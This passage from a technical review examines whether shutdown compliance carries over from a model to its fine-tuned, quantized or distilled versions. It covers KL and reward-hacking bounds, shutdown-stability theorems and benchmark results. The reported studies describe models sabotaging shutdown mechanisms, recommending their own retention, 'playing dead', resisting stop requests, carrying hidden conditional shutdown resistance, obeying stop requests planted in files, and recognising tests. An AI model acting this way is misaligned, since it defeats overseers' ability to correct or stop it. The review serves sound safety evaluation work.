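Ratio limits also carry over to derivatives of derivatives, because the factors multiply. Limits on TV distance carry over too, because they add. KL limits don't carry over this way. *RL, but Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) shows this with a two-outcome example. Suppose a trusted model never takes some action, while a base model and its derivative each take it 0.5% of the time. The KL from the derivative to the base model is zero, and the KL from the trusted model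 to the base model is 0.005 nats, but the KL from the derivative to the trusted model is infinite.

### Fine-tuning with a KL penalty

Developers often use KL to restrain a model during training as well as to compare finished ones. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a reward model learns from people's judgments to score replies, and the language model then trains to get high scores. The reward model makes mistakes, so developers subtract a penalty for moving away from the base model:

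$$\mathbb E_{y\sim q}[U(y)]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p)$$

Here $U$ is the reward and $\beta$ is the penalty per nat of KL. The model in training is the first argument of the KL, so the first two columns of limits in the table show how much its behavior can change at a given KL. Training also favors some of those changes, since the extra reward from any behavior that the reward model overrates justifies some increase in KL.

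#### Rewards with heavy tails

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) expresses the reward as $U=V+X$, where $V$ is the true quality of a reply and $X$ is the reward model's error. The outcome depends on how quickly very large values become rare. A distribution has a heavy tail if the probability of exceeding $t$ falls more slowly than any exponential $e^{-at}$, and a light tail otherwise.

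If the reward has a heavy tail under the base model, Kwa and colleagues prove that some fine-tuned model has an average reward as high as one likes and a KL as small as one likes. To construct it, pick a high threshold $t$ and raise the probability of exceeding it to $c/t$. Those replies each earn more than $t$, so they add about $c$ or more to the average. The cost in KL is roughly

$$\frac ct\,\ln\frac{c/t}{\Pr_p[U>t]}$$

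and with a heavy tail, the logarithm grows more slowly than $t$, so the cost goes to zero. For $c=10$, the cost with one heavy tail and one light tail is:

| Threshold $t$ | New probability of exceeding it | KL if the original probability is $t^{-3}$ | KL if it is $e^{-t}$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | 1.06 nats | 9.7 nats |
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.15 nats | 9.9 nats |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001% | 0.0003 nats | 10.0 nats |

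With the heavy tail, the distance needed for the same gain in average reward becomes almost zero, while the light tail requires about 10 nats at any threshold.

The construction works for language models because generating text only appends tokens, and the reward depends only on the finished text. The KL of the entire reply goes to zero, not just the average per token. If the true quality has a light tail, its average returns to the base model's level while the reward keeps rising. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure once people aim for it.

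Kwa and colleagues also prove that when KL is small, the average of any light-tailed quantity stays close to its value under the base model. A failure to shut down counts as 0 or 1, so it can't have a heavy tail, and its rate approaches the base model's rate as the total KL goes to zero. In the last row of the table, the fine-tuned model produces the overrated replies only once in 100,000 times, which may still be too often, depending on what those replies do.

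If the error also has a light tail and is independent of the true quality, loosening the penalty can raise the true quality without limit. Independence is a strong assumption, and Kwa and colleagues think real reward models violate it. For example, suppose quality follows a normal distribution and the error is large only for replies of middling quality. Even if the errors average zero at every level of quality, the highest-scoring replies will mostly be middling ones with large positive errors.

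Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in the rewards from two open reward models. They scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens with both models, and 16,000 replies from a Llama chat model with the larger one, Starling 7B. The reward distributions mostly looked light-tailed. They also searched for token sequences that Starling would overrate. A policy that used the best sequence they found 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of 13.35 nats and raise the average reward by only about 0.02. The search covered a tiny part of the possible sequences, so it can't rule out worse ones. Even if the rewards were heavy-tailed, training might not find the low-KL solution, because many other solutions also have a high reward.

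Capping the reward removes heavy tails but can introduce a new error. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a stock-trading agent, whose reward would no longer depend on the size of an extreme loss.

#### A base model that only imitates a trusted one

Cohen and colleagues raise a different problem, which can arise without heavy tails. Suppose developers trust a group of people never to do something, train a base model to imitate those people, and then fine-tune it with a KL penalty. The penalty limits how far the fine-tuned model can move from the base model, but the developers' trust is in the people. As the two-outcome example showed, a small distance from the base model doesn't guarantee any limit on the distance from the people.

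Their main theorem is about an ideal imitator that considers every computer program that could be generating the people's actions. It gives a program of $n$ bits an initial weight of $2^{-n}$, updates the weights as it sees more data, and averages the programs' predictions. The argument has four steps:

1. Take any program that predicts the people well, and a simple event that has never happened before, such as a conversation dated 2030.
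2. Build a second program that behaves exactly like the first until the event, and afterwards pursues a nearly maximal reward. This takes some number $\Delta$ of extra bits, to describe the event, the reward and the search for a good policy.
3. The second program's weight is at least $2^{-\Delta}$ times the first's. The data can't change this ratio, because the two programs have made identical predictions so far.
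4. After the event, about that share of the imitator's prediction is therefore the reward-seeking policy itself. An agent can adopt this policy at a total cost of about $\Delta\ln 2$ nats.

If the extra description takes 100 bits, the total divergence is about 69 nats, however long the agent then runs. Over 100,000 tokens, that averages 0.0007 nats per token, about half the divergence measured with llama.cpp for an 8-bit copy of Llama 3 8B, although llama.cpp computes it in the opposite direction, with the original model first.

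More training data barely helps. As simple events occur in the data, the simplest event that has yet to occur takes more bits to describe. But Cohen and colleagues prove that this number of bits grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity.

The theorem shows that a dangerous policy fits within the limit if obtaining nearly maximal reward is dangerous and the agent is capable enough to find the policy. No computer can run the ideal imitator exactly, and real language models only resemble it. The problem is still relevant to distillation. Fine-tuning a student with a penalty for moving away from its starting point does not limit its distance from the teacher.

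Cohen and colleagues tested part of the argument with Mixtral, an open language model, as the base. An agent played a teacher in a written conversation and earned a reward when the student's replies sounded positive. The researchers gave each conversation of up to 256 tokens a fixed KL budget of 10 or 20 nats instead of a penalty. The agent learned to say nothing, because an empty answer from the student counted as neutral and earned half the maximum reward. With 20 nats, it also switched from double to single line spacing to fit in more turns.

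The agent used most of the KL budget on its first few silent turns. After that, further silence added little KL because the base model continued the pattern. Ten nats correspond to a factor of about 22,000. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 real conversations has a teacher who keeps answering a shy student with silence, so the agent was probably further from human behavior than from the base model. When they made the conversations longer but kept the same total budget, silence was as common as before with 10 nats and more common with 20, although the KL per token had fallen. They advise developers to watch the total KL instead of the average per token.

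The experiment has only three successful training runs at each budget, and the failure it found, silence, is mild. The experiment supports the claim that a base model gives simple, unhuman behavior enough probability for an agent to exploit. It does not test whether the best ways of getting reward are simple, which the theorem also requires.

A finite KL guarantees that if the base model assigns an outcome zero probability, the fine-tuned model does too. This guarantee seldom applies in practice, because language models assign almost every token a nonzero probability. A limit on TV doesn't guarantee even this. Cohen and colleagues prove that under a TV limit, the only actions that become more likely are those that maximize reward, even if the base model is perfectly trustworthy.

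Their proposed remedy is a pessimistic imitator, which gives each action the lowest probability that any plausible model of the people gives it. If three plausible models give an action probabilities of 0%, 1% and 20%, their equally weighted average is 7%, but the pessimistic imitator gives the action 0%. As long as the true model is among the plausible ones, the imitator never gives an action a higher probability than the people do. This is a one-sided ratio limit with $c=1$, so any KL limit relative to the imitator also holds relative to the people.

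The lowest probabilities usually add up to less than 1. With the remaining probability, the imitator asks a person for help. Cohen and colleagues prove that these requests become rare over time, but nobody has yet found a practical way to build the imitator.

### Shutdown in a slightly different environment

None of these bounds is specific to shutdown. In *Quantifying Stability of Non-Power-Seeking in Artificial Agents*, Gunter, Liokumovich and Krakovna (2024) ask whether an agent that shuts down in one setting will also do so in a similar one. They describe a setting as a Markov decision process: a set of states, the actions an agent can take, and the probability that each action leads from one state to another. Some states are safe, meaning the agent can't leave once it enters them, and the simplest example is being switched off. A stricter definition could count only shutdowns within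 five minutes of the agent's start, or only those where the agent has not copied itself elsewhere.

For a language model, the actions are tokens. Each state combines the model's internal representation of its input, a list of numbers known as an embedding, with facts about the world that the model doesn't see. The model itself stays fixed. Gunter and colleagues measure the distance between two environments as

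$$d=\tfrac12\,|S|\,b\,\lVert\delta S\rVert_1+\lVert\delta T\rVert_1$$

The first term covers changes in the model's inputs. Here $|S|$ is the number of states, $\lVert\delta S\rVert_1$ is the total distance their embeddings move, and $b$ is an upper limit on how fast the model's token probabilities change as an embedding moves. The second term adds up all changes in the probabilities that actions lead from one state to another.

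Their Theorem 6.5 states that for small enough $d$, the probability of eventually shutting down falls by less than

$$\frac{1}{1-\lambda}\left(1+\frac{1}{1-\lambda}\right)|S_{\text{safe}}|\;d$$

where $|S_{\text{safe}}|$ is the number of safe states. To find $\lambda$, list the probabilities of moving between states from which the agent can still reach shutdown, and take the largest eigenvalue of that matrix. It is roughly the factor by which the chance of still being in those states shrinks at each step.

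If a running agent has a 1% chance of shutting down at each step, $\lambda$ is 0.99. With one safe state, the factor is $100\times101=10{,}100$. To guarantee that the shutdown probability falls by less than one percentage point, $d$ must be below about one in a million. With $b=1$ and 1,000 states, far fewer than a language model has, the embeddings could then move by a total of only about two billionths.

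The factor is large because effects add up over time. Changing one step's probabilities affects both the chance of shutting down at that step and the chance of still being on track at every later step. The first effect contributes the sum $1+\lambda+\lambda^2+\dots=1/(1-\lambda)$, and the second contributes the square of that sum.

The real loss can be much smaller than the formula allows. Suppose a change in the environment gives the agent a 0.01% chance at each step of entering a state where nobody can shut it down, and reduces its chance of continuing by the same amount. The agent now eventually shuts down with probability 0.01/0.0101, or 99.0%, so the loss is one percentage point. The distance is 0.0002, for which the formula allows a loss of 202 points, although a probability can't fall by more than 100.

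Gunter and colleagues acknowledge that the bound may be too weak for practical use. They also expect the problem to get worse with more capable models, which are better at distinguishing a test from real use. The embeddings of test inputs and real inputs would then be further apart, though evaluators can measure this distance.

The theorem's definition of safety is also weak, because an agent counts as safe if it shuts down at any time, even after resisting for a while. Adding a one-in-a-million chance of shutdown to every step makes any agent in this model certain to shut down eventually, and therefore safe by this definition.

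#### Playing dead

Gunter and colleagues also study agents that come close to maximizing a known reward. For these agents, they use another distance, the bisimulation metric, under which two states are close if the same actions earn similar rewards in both and lead to states that are themselves close. Suppose every agent within $\varepsilon$ of the best possible reward in the original environment shuts down within $N$ steps on average. Then in any sufficiently similar environment, every agent within $\varepsilon/2$ of the best possible reward shuts down within $N+1$ steps on average, provided that no unsafe state is too close to a safe one.

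Without that condition, an arbitrarily small change can break the guarantee. The counterexample adds a state that closely resembles shutdown, and every action that used to lead to shutdown now leads to this state. The agent can stay there almost indefinitely, but at each step it can also choose an action that earns a reward of $\delta$ and has a small probability $\delta$ of returning it to work. In the real shutdown state, it would earn nothing and never return.

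The distance between the two states is at most about $\delta/(1-\gamma+\gamma\delta)$, where $\gamma$ is the discount factor, the weight of the next step's reward relative to this one's. With $\gamma=0.9$ and $\delta=0.001$, that is less than 0.01. Someone who watched the agent for 100 steps would have about a 90% chance of seeing it do nothing the whole time. A smaller $\delta$ makes the environments harder to tell apart, but the agent still never reaches the real shutdown state, however long it runs.

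Gunter and colleagues call this "playing dead" and compare it to behavior seen in experiments with digital organisms. A test that only checks whether an agent has stopped acting would miss it, but the distance in Theorem 6.5 would detect it, because redirecting every shutdown greatly changes the transition probabilities, however similar the two states are.

#### Changing the model instead

Theorem 6.5 is about a fixed model in a changing environment. Quantization, distillation and fine-tuning change the model instead, so the theorem as stated doesn't apply to them.

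Part of Gunter and colleagues' proof might also apply when the model changes instead of the environment. They first turn the change in environment into a change in the probability of moving from each state to each other state, then bound the effect on shutdown. A different model in the same environment would change those probabilities too, but the bound would then depend on the change in the model's behavior summed over all states, including rare ones. An average KL over sampled text does not usefully limit that sum.

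Gunter and colleagues suggest, as future work, replacing their distance with KL divergence to compare a base model with a version fine-tuned by RLHF. They note that KL might suit this purpose because, with the base model as the first argument, it is infinite if fine-tuning makes any previously possible transition impossible. A finite KL would therefore mean that no existing route to shutdown has disappeared completely, though a route could still become extremely unlikely.

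### Approximately trained agents that create others

Nayebi extends the single-step bound for agents with an imperfectly learned objective to an agent that plays $T$ rounds with a person. In each round, the agent can ask for approval, act without it, or switch itself off. Its reward combines scores for deferring to the person, keeping the off switch usable, telling the truth, avoiding irreversible effects and doing the task, weighted so that the safety scores outweigh the task score.

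A failure means that in some round, the agent doesn't wait for approval, lies or has an irreversible effect. Nayebi bounds its probability by

$$\left(\varepsilon_{\text{ctrl}}+\frac{4\,\varepsilon_{\text{model}}}{1-\gamma}\right)C_\Delta\left(1+\frac1\gamma+\dots+\frac1{\gamma^{T-1}}\right)$$

Here $\varepsilon_{\text{model}}$ is again the largest error in the learned reward, and $\varepsilon_{\text{ctrl}}$ is how far the agent falls short of the best possible total reward. $C_\Delta$ is smaller when the safety scores outweigh the task by a wider margin. If both errors are zero, the agent never fails.

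The last factor grows quickly with the number of rounds because the agent's total reward discounts later rounds, so a high failure rate near the end may lower the total only slightly. With $\gamma=0.05$ and five rounds, the factor is already 168,421. A larger $\gamma$ would reduce it, but the proof also requires the safety margins to exceed everything the agent could gain in later rounds. Nayebi says that this requires a $\gamma$ below 1/3 or a cap on rewards. The possible later gains include all four safety scores, while the smallest margin depends on only one of them, so without a cap the paper's own definitions imply a stricter limit, below 1/9, at which the agent barely plans ahead.

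The theorem also covers any agents that the original agent creates, on the assumption that they inherit the original agent's values exactly. An agent that trained a small student model to take over its work would not meet this assumption, since the student would only approximate those values.

Nayebi proves that no algorithm can decide, for every agent with altered values, whether the agent will ever violate the safety conditions. Such an algorithm could also decide whether an arbitrary program ever stops (the halting problem), which is known to be impossible. An evaluator can run the agent many times for a fixed number of steps and estimate how often it violates the conditions. But Nayebi's version of this check passes any agent with an estimated violation rate below one quarter, so it would miss a rare failure to shut down.

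## Shutdown requests put to models and their variants

The most direct way to test whether a copy shuts down is to tell it to shut down. Researchers have built several shutdown tests, which measure different things. In one, they ask a model whether a company should replace it. In another, they order it to stop mid-task, and in a third, they check whether it tampers with the mechanism that would switch it off.

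### Advice about replacement

In *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models*, Migliarini, Pereira Pizzini and colleagues (2026) ask a model to recommend whether a company should keep its current system or switch to a proposed replacement. The model makes each decision twice, once in the role of the current system and once in the role of the replacement. Both versions give the same benchmark scores, with the replacement scoring up to five percentage points higher on average.

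A model that looked only at the scores would give the same advice in both roles. The self-preservation rate is the share of the 1,000 scenarios in which it recommends whichever system it is playing:

$$\text{rate}=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf 1\left[\text{keeps the old system when deployed, and switches when it is the candidate}\right]$$

A model that always recommends the old system scores zero, since its advice doesn't depend on its role. A model that chose between the two at random would score 25%. Most of the 23 models scored above 40%, including GPT-5.2 at 61.3%, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 3.5%. A low rate doesn't prove good judgment, because Claude Sonnet 4.5 also argued against its own role both times in 23.7% of scenarios, and in a separate test it accepted replacement by models with worse scores.

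Migliarini and colleagues also ran the test on several versions of the same models:

| Model | Version | Self-preservation rate | Standard deviation between runs (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 16 bits | 66.2% | 2.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | FP8 (8-bit floating point) | 64.0% | 1.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | INT4 (4-bit integers) | 42.2% | 4.5 |
| Qwen3-30B-Instruct | 16 bits | 76.6% | 1.9 |
| Qwen3-30B-Instruct | FP8 | 76.5% | 2.3 |
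| Qwen3-30B-Thinking | 16 bits | 33.2% | 14.9 |
| Qwen3-30B-Thinking | FP8 | 30.2% | 15.6 |

FP8 quantization barely changed the rates, although the Thinking model varies so much between runs that its result is weak evidence. Fine-tuning made a much larger difference. The Instruct and Thinking models share a base model, but their rates differ by 43 points. Turning off step-by-step reasoning in Qwen3-8B raised its rate from 41.6% to 85.6% without changing the weights.

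The 22-point drop for the 4-bit Llama may reflect damage rather than improvement. A copy that answered at random in 58% of the scenarios and otherwise behaved like the original would also score 42%. Migliarini and colleagues suggest that heavy rounding makes the model worse at inventing consistent reasons to keep itself. They saw something similar in small distilled models, which often failed to understand that "your model" referred to them and so judged the case as outsiders. Such a derivative gets a low score without being any more willing to shut down. Counts of all four combinations of answers would help distinguish a consistent model from a confused one.

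The test also measures advice, and none of its scenarios contains an order to stop. A model could argue against its own replacement and still shut down when told to. Part of the rate probably reflects a model playing its assigned role. Qwen3-30B-Instruct's rate fell from 76.6% to 48.3% when it was instructed to put the company's interests above its own, and was still 32.1% when it was instructed to accept replacement.

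### Stop requests in the middle of recorded work

Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026) test obedience more directly in *ShutdownMod*. They take a recording of an agent at work, cut it off at some point, add a stop request and let a model write the next reply. The six requests include a plain "stop now", a scheduled shutdown, a production emergency and a warning that the token budget is nearly used up. The model can stop, postpone, refuse, or first ask the test software to check the request's digital signature. The software blocks any task commands the model issues.

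A reply counts as non-compliant if the model postpones, refuses or tries to carry on with the task. An empty or malformed reply counts neither as non-compliance nor as a stop. Seven models each faced six requests at ten points in 150 recordings, which makes 63,000 tests. A third of the recordings came from SWE-bench Verified, where agents fix bugs, a third from Terminal-Bench 2, where they solve tasks on a command line, and a third from SWE-chat, a collection of real developers' sessions with coding agents. The table gives the rate of non-compliance, with the share of clear stops in parentheses:

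| Model | SWE-bench Verified | Terminal-Bench 2 | SWE-chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 0.9% (97.4%) | 11.7% (73.9%) | 6.1% (89.9%) |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 3.6% (87.6%) | 8.5% (71.5%) | 1.7% (97.4%) |
| Kimi K3 | 0.3% (96.3%) | 3.9% (94.1%) | 1.8% (93.1%) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.6% (99.2%) | 1.1% (98.8%) | 0.0% (100.0%) |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.0% (100.0%) | 0.4% (99.4%) | 0.0% (98.6%) |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 0.03% (100.0%) | 0.3% (99.7%) | 0.0% (98.0%) |
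| Fable 5 | 0.1% (97.1%) | 0.0% (93.9%) | 0.0% (99.9%) |

Qwen fails to comply with shutdown requests 13 times as often on Terminal-Bench as on SWE-bench. Someone who had tested it only on SWE-bench's bug-fixing tasks would have reported that it almost always complies. The tasks may not be the only cause of the difference, because the request is also delivered differently. On SWE-bench it replaces the output of the last command, while on Terminal-Bench it appears at the end of that output, where it looks more like text inserted by an attacker. On Terminal-Bench, the most common reason models gave for not complying was that the request seemed suspicious, and most of those replies came from Qwen.

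The failure rate also varies within each set of recordings. On Terminal-Bench, Qwen failed to comply with 27.5% of requests that cited a production emergency and 2.3% of those that cancelled the task. It failed on 21.6% of requests in the first tenth of a recording and 2.9% in the last tenth. On SWE-bench, DeepSeek's rate rose from 1.6% in the first tenth to 6.1% in the last. The ranking of two models can also depend on the wording of the request. On SWE-chat, Qwen failed on 18.2% of plain stop requests and Kimi on none, but Kimi did worse on production emergencies, at 7.4% against 5.6%.

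Some of the measured failures are mistakes in using the controls. In 18.5% of the non-compliant SWE-chat replies for which Biyani and colleagues could assign a reason, the model agreed to stop but chose the command for postponing. That share was 46.2% for plain stop requests. A quantized copy that follows formats slightly less well than its original could therefore seem more resistant only because it makes more of these mistakes.

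#### Letting the agent check the request

In earlier runs, the models had no way to verify who was asking. Non-compliance was then much higher for most of them, reaching 47.5% for Qwen and 23.0% for Fable 5 on Terminal-Bench. These rates aren't directly comparable with those in the table, because the earlier runs counted every reply without a clear stop as a failure. Applying that stricter count to both sets of Terminal-Bench runs gives:

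| Model | No clear stop, with signature check | No clear stop, without it |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 26.1% | 47.5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 28.5% | 6.7% |
| Kimi K3 | 5.9% | 29.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.2% | 4.0% |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.6% | 7.3% |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% |
| Fable 5 | 6.1% | 23.0% |

Six of the seven models stopped more often when they could check that the request was genuine, though Qwen's failures roughly halved instead of falling by three quarters. DeepSeek, the seventh, stopped far less often with the check available, perhaps because the longer instructions gave it more ways to send an invalid reply. On SWE-chat, 60.8% of the non-compliant replies came after the model had confirmed the request's signature.

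Stopping is not always the right response to a shutdown request. Biyani and colleagues also hid a stop request from someone without authority in files and query results that the agents read during their tasks. Gemini 3.1 Pro obeyed 26 of 32 such requests, Fable 5 obeyed one, and Qwen obeyed none. A test that only counts stops would give a derivative credit for obeying anyone, so a comparison between a model and its derivative needs both genuine and planted requests.

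The test also can't show that a running process would end when a model says it will stop, and a model that had persuaded its operator never to request a shutdown would pass.

### Resistance or unclear instructions

Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish (2026), in *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs*, ran more than 100,000 trials in which 13 models worked on a simple task that a shutdown mechanism would interrupt. Several models, including Grok 4, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, sometimes sabotaged the mechanism to finish the task. Some did so in up to 97% of trials, even though the instructions explicitly told them not to interfere. How often models sabotaged the mechanism depended on how strong and clear that instruction was. Surprisingly, they obeyed it less often when it was in the system prompt, which normally carries the operator's standing instructions.

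Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* offers a simpler explanation for earlier results from the same group. In its version of the experiment, Gemini 2.5 Pro works through a series of math problems and learns that requesting the next one will shut down its machine. To comply, the model must request it immediately, even though it will then be unable to submit its answers. A model that first tries to save its work fails.

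Compliance depended almost entirely on the instructions. The model complied in 7% of 1,000 trials when nothing had prepared it for a shutdown. Compliance rose to 84% when the instructions warned that a shutdown message might come and told the model to comply, and to 100% when they added that this took priority over everything else. It stayed at 100% when the message said the model would be wiped and replaced with a newer one. Gemini also complied every time when the shutdown request came after the task was finished.

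Google DeepMind concludes that the model was unsure which of two instructions mattered more, and that the experiment is weak evidence of a drive to survive. A commenter objected that the model might still be reasoning that it must stay on to finish its work, even if a clear instruction outweighs that reasoning. One of the researchers replied that reasoning about a single assigned task is enough to explain the results, and that the results neither show nor rule out a more general drive.

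Which explanation is right matters less when comparing two versions of a model. If obedience depends on correctly ranking two instructions, it can change whenever compression or training affects how a model interprets its instructions. A copy that fully obeys the clearest instructions could still do worse than its original on the vaguer ones that people often write. A comparison should therefore include both clear and vague instructions.

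### One shutdown test on many versions of a model

Researchers have given the same shutdown test to a model and its fine-tuned version more often than to a model and its quantized or distilled version. In *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects*, Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues (2026) searched for small training sets that look ordinary but change how Qwen3-1.7B behaves on unrelated prompts. Each set had about 150 examples and was aimed at one of eight behaviors, such as resisting shutdown or talking like someone from the nineteenth century.

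For 64 of these training sets, eight per behavior, Ye and colleagues also checked for effects they had not aimed for. Of the 64 sets, 67% raised the model's score on shutdown resistance, including at least 35 of the 56 aimed at other behaviors. Ye and colleagues think that fine-tuning simply made the model more willing to engage with questions about shutdown, which the original model often answered with disclaimers or stock refusals. The search also favored training sets with side effects, so ordinary ones probably shift the score less often. Even so, a company can't assume from the subject of its training data that responses to shutdown will stay the same. Machine-learning researchers who read the training sets did little better than chance at predicting their side effects.

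In *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models*, de la Fuente and Conmy (2026) deliberately trained Qwen3.5-4B to argue for its own continued operation. They then tested the resulting versions on the same 36 scenarios about shutdown, replacement or loss of access. Another model played the user for up to eight turns and then scored the transcript from 1 (no resistance) to 10 (persistent, strategic resistance). In one scenario, a university help desk that was changing its accounts asked a trained version for a short incident note. That version kept recommending that the university leave it running, and scored 8.

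They also ran the test three times on the same model, and the average score had a standard deviation of 0.216. If two versions each take the test once, their scores must differ by about 0.6 points for audit noise to be an unlikely explanation at the 5% level. Variation between training runs adds further uncertainty.

Later training can also remove good behavior. De la Fuente and Conmy took a version of Qwen3-32B fine-tuned to be less self-interested and trained it further on harmless, unrelated examples. The model's score on a difficult science test recovered, but at the worst point it had lost 88% of the improvement in its behavior. A version that had first been trained on documents about the intended behavior lost 39%. Each figure comes from a single training run. A customer who fine-tunes a safe model on harmless data could undo some of its safety training even as its benchmark scores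 go up.

No published study appears to have compared how often a model and its own quantized or distilled copy obey the same stop requests. Migliarini and colleagues came closest by testing 8-bit and 4-bit models, but those models only gave advice. Biyani and colleagues tested separate models but no copies of them.

### A paired test

Such a comparison would not be hard to set up with existing methods. An evaluator could take 50 recorded sessions, cut each at ten points and add six versions of a stop request, which gives 3,000 prompts. The reference model and the derivative would both answer every prompt with the same settings. SWE-chat already gives every model identical recordings, whereas on the other two benchmarks each model continued its own recording.

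Each session contributes 60 pairs of replies. Let $b_i$ be the number of pairs in session $i$ in which only the derivative fails to stop, and $c_i$ the number in which only the reference model fails. The difference between their failure rates is

$$\Delta=\frac1{50}\sum_{i=1}^{50}\frac{b_i-c_i}{60}$$

Suppose the derivative fails 30 times and the reference model never does, so $\Delta$ is one percentage point. If the 30 failures come from 30 different sessions, the 95% margin of error is about 0.2 points and the difference is clear. If they all come from one session, the margin is about 2 points, and the difference may be due more to that session than to the derivative.

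The evaluator should also run the reference model a second time with new random draws to measure the noise floor. Several planted requests would help detect a derivative that shuts down no matter who asks.

#### What 3,000 clean trials show

If the derivative never fails in 3,000 trials, the 3/n rule bounds its failure rate at 0.1%, provided that the trials are independent. But the 60 trials from each session share the same project, task and style of conversation. If a model either always stops in a given session or never does, the 3,000 trials count as only 50, and the bound rises to about 6%.

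The truth is probably somewhere between. Survey statisticians handle this with an effective number of independent trials:

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{3000}{1+59\rho}$$

Here $\rho$ is the correlation between the outcomes of two trials in the same session. At $\rho=0$ this gives 3,000 trials, and at $\rho=1$ it gives 50. A run with no failures contains no information about $\rho$, because $\rho$ is estimated from how failures cluster within sessions.

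Models that do fail can give a rough idea of how much clustering matters. Biyani and colleagues computed their margins of error by resampling whole tasks. For Qwen on Terminal-Bench, the interval is 1.8 times as wide as it would be if every reply were independent, and for DeepSeek on SWE-bench it is 3.5 times as wide. Clustering divides the effective number of trials by the square of these factors, so 3,000 trials without a failure would bound the failure rate at about 0.3% with clustering like Qwen's and about 1.2% with clustering like DeepSeek's.

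The test is also limited because it uses only six wordings of the request. Even if these had been a random sample of everything people might say, six clean results would only rule out that more than 39% of wordings cause failures. Adding sessions and wordings would improve the test far more than making extra cuts in the same recordings.

### Which inputs to compare on

A paired test still depends on where its prompts come from. The main candidates differ in what they can show about shutdown:

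| Inputs | What a comparison can reveal | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| General text | Broad damage from compression, at low cost | Almost everything about refusals, tools and stop requests |
| Real traffic | Changes that users will notice | Rare requests, and uses that nobody has tried yet |
| The reference model's outputs | Behavior that the derivative has lost | Situations that only the derivative gets into |
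| The derivative's own outputs | New behavior and errors that build up | Behavior of the original that the derivative no longer reaches |
| Shutdown situations | Failure rates for the situations in the test | Other wordings and settings, and differences between tests and real use |
| Worst cases | Failures that are possible at all | How often they happen |

Testing on general text is useful for rejecting badly damaged copies. But passing such a test gives little reason to expect that a copy will respond to a stop request the same way the original does, as the example with one stop request in a million prompts showed.

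Real traffic contains genuine stop requests in people's own words, but collecting enough of them may take a long time. If one prompt in a million were a stop request, a service that answers ten million prompts a day would need 300 days to collect 3,000. SWE-chat is a compromise that combines real work with artificial requests. Its 50 sessions are also a narrow sample, since each began with a single task and took between 8 and 60 tool calls.

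#### Whose outputs

Recorded sessions can also mislead, because the derivative might never have reached the recorded situation on its own. Suppose a distilled agent has a 1% chance at each step of getting stuck in a loop of failed retries in which it ignores stop requests, while its teacher never gets stuck. Recordings of the teacher contain no such loops, so the distilled agent could pass every test based on them. After 100 steps on its own, it would have a 63% chance of being stuck.

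Using only the derivative's recordings has the opposite weakness. If the original model always pauses for approval before deleting files and the derivative doesn't, the derivative's recordings contain no pauses at which to test it. An even mixture of both models' recordings is a reasonable solution. Each kind of situation is at least half as common in the mixture as in either model's work, so a failure that is common in either setting still affects the average. However, someone has to run the derivative on whole tasks, which is slower than scoring existing text.

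#### Searching for the worst case

A determined search for prompts will probably make almost any model, including the original, ignore a shutdown request, so evaluators learn more by comparing how much effort each version takes. If an evaluator needs 10,000 attempts for the original and 50 for the derivative, the derivative is clearly less reliable, even if neither fails on ordinary requests.

Searches can miss behavior that depends on an unexpected condition. In *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3-8B to argue against its own shutdown only when its instructions said that nobody would review its replies. They then tried ten kinds of prompts designed to expose hidden behavior, with 100 replies to each. The altered model showed signs of the hidden behavior as often as a control version did.

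Kane and colleagues instead train both models briefly on 450 open examples of the suspected behavior, changing only a small random share of the weights. When they changed 5% of the weights, the model that already had the hidden behavior learned it faster than the control. The method also distinguished seven fine-tuned models from their common parent, Qwen3-14B, though none had a hidden behavior related to shutdown. An evaluator must be able to fine-tune both models and have a good guess about which behavior to look for, though shutdown is an obvious guess. Kane and colleagues have not compared the method with other audits under realistic conditions.

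#### Weighting by stakes

Most averages count every failure equally, although ignoring an emergency stop can do far more harm than finishing a cancelled task. To take this into account, an evaluator can give each situation $x$ a cost $C(x)$ as well as a frequency $D(x)$. With $r(x)$ and $s(x)$ for the failure rates of the reference model and the derivative, the expected extra harm from using the derivative is

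$$\sum_x D(x)\,C(x)\,\big(s(x)-r(x)\big)$$

Suppose that 99% of stop requests are routine and 1% are emergencies, and that ignoring an emergency request does 1,000 times as much harm as ignoring a routine one. One copy ignores 2% of the routine requests and no emergencies. Another ignores 0.1% of the routine requests and 1% of the emergencies. The second copy fails about one-eighteenth as often overall, but its expected harm is about five times as high.

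The weights given to each kind of failure are partly guesses, so a report should also give the failure rate for each kind of request so that readers can apply their own. The choice of weights matters for Qwen 3.8 27B on Terminal-Bench, which did worst on production emergencies, probably the most urgent of the six requests, and best on cancelled tasks.

### Models that recognize a test

All of these comparisons assume that a model responds to a test as it would in real use, but there are signs that this isn't always true. When Gemini 2.5 Pro failed to comply in the math experiment, its written reasoning often included the possibility that the shutdown message was part of the puzzle. This happened in 33% of failures without advance instructions and 89% of failures with advance instructions to comply, though there were fewer failures with the instructions.

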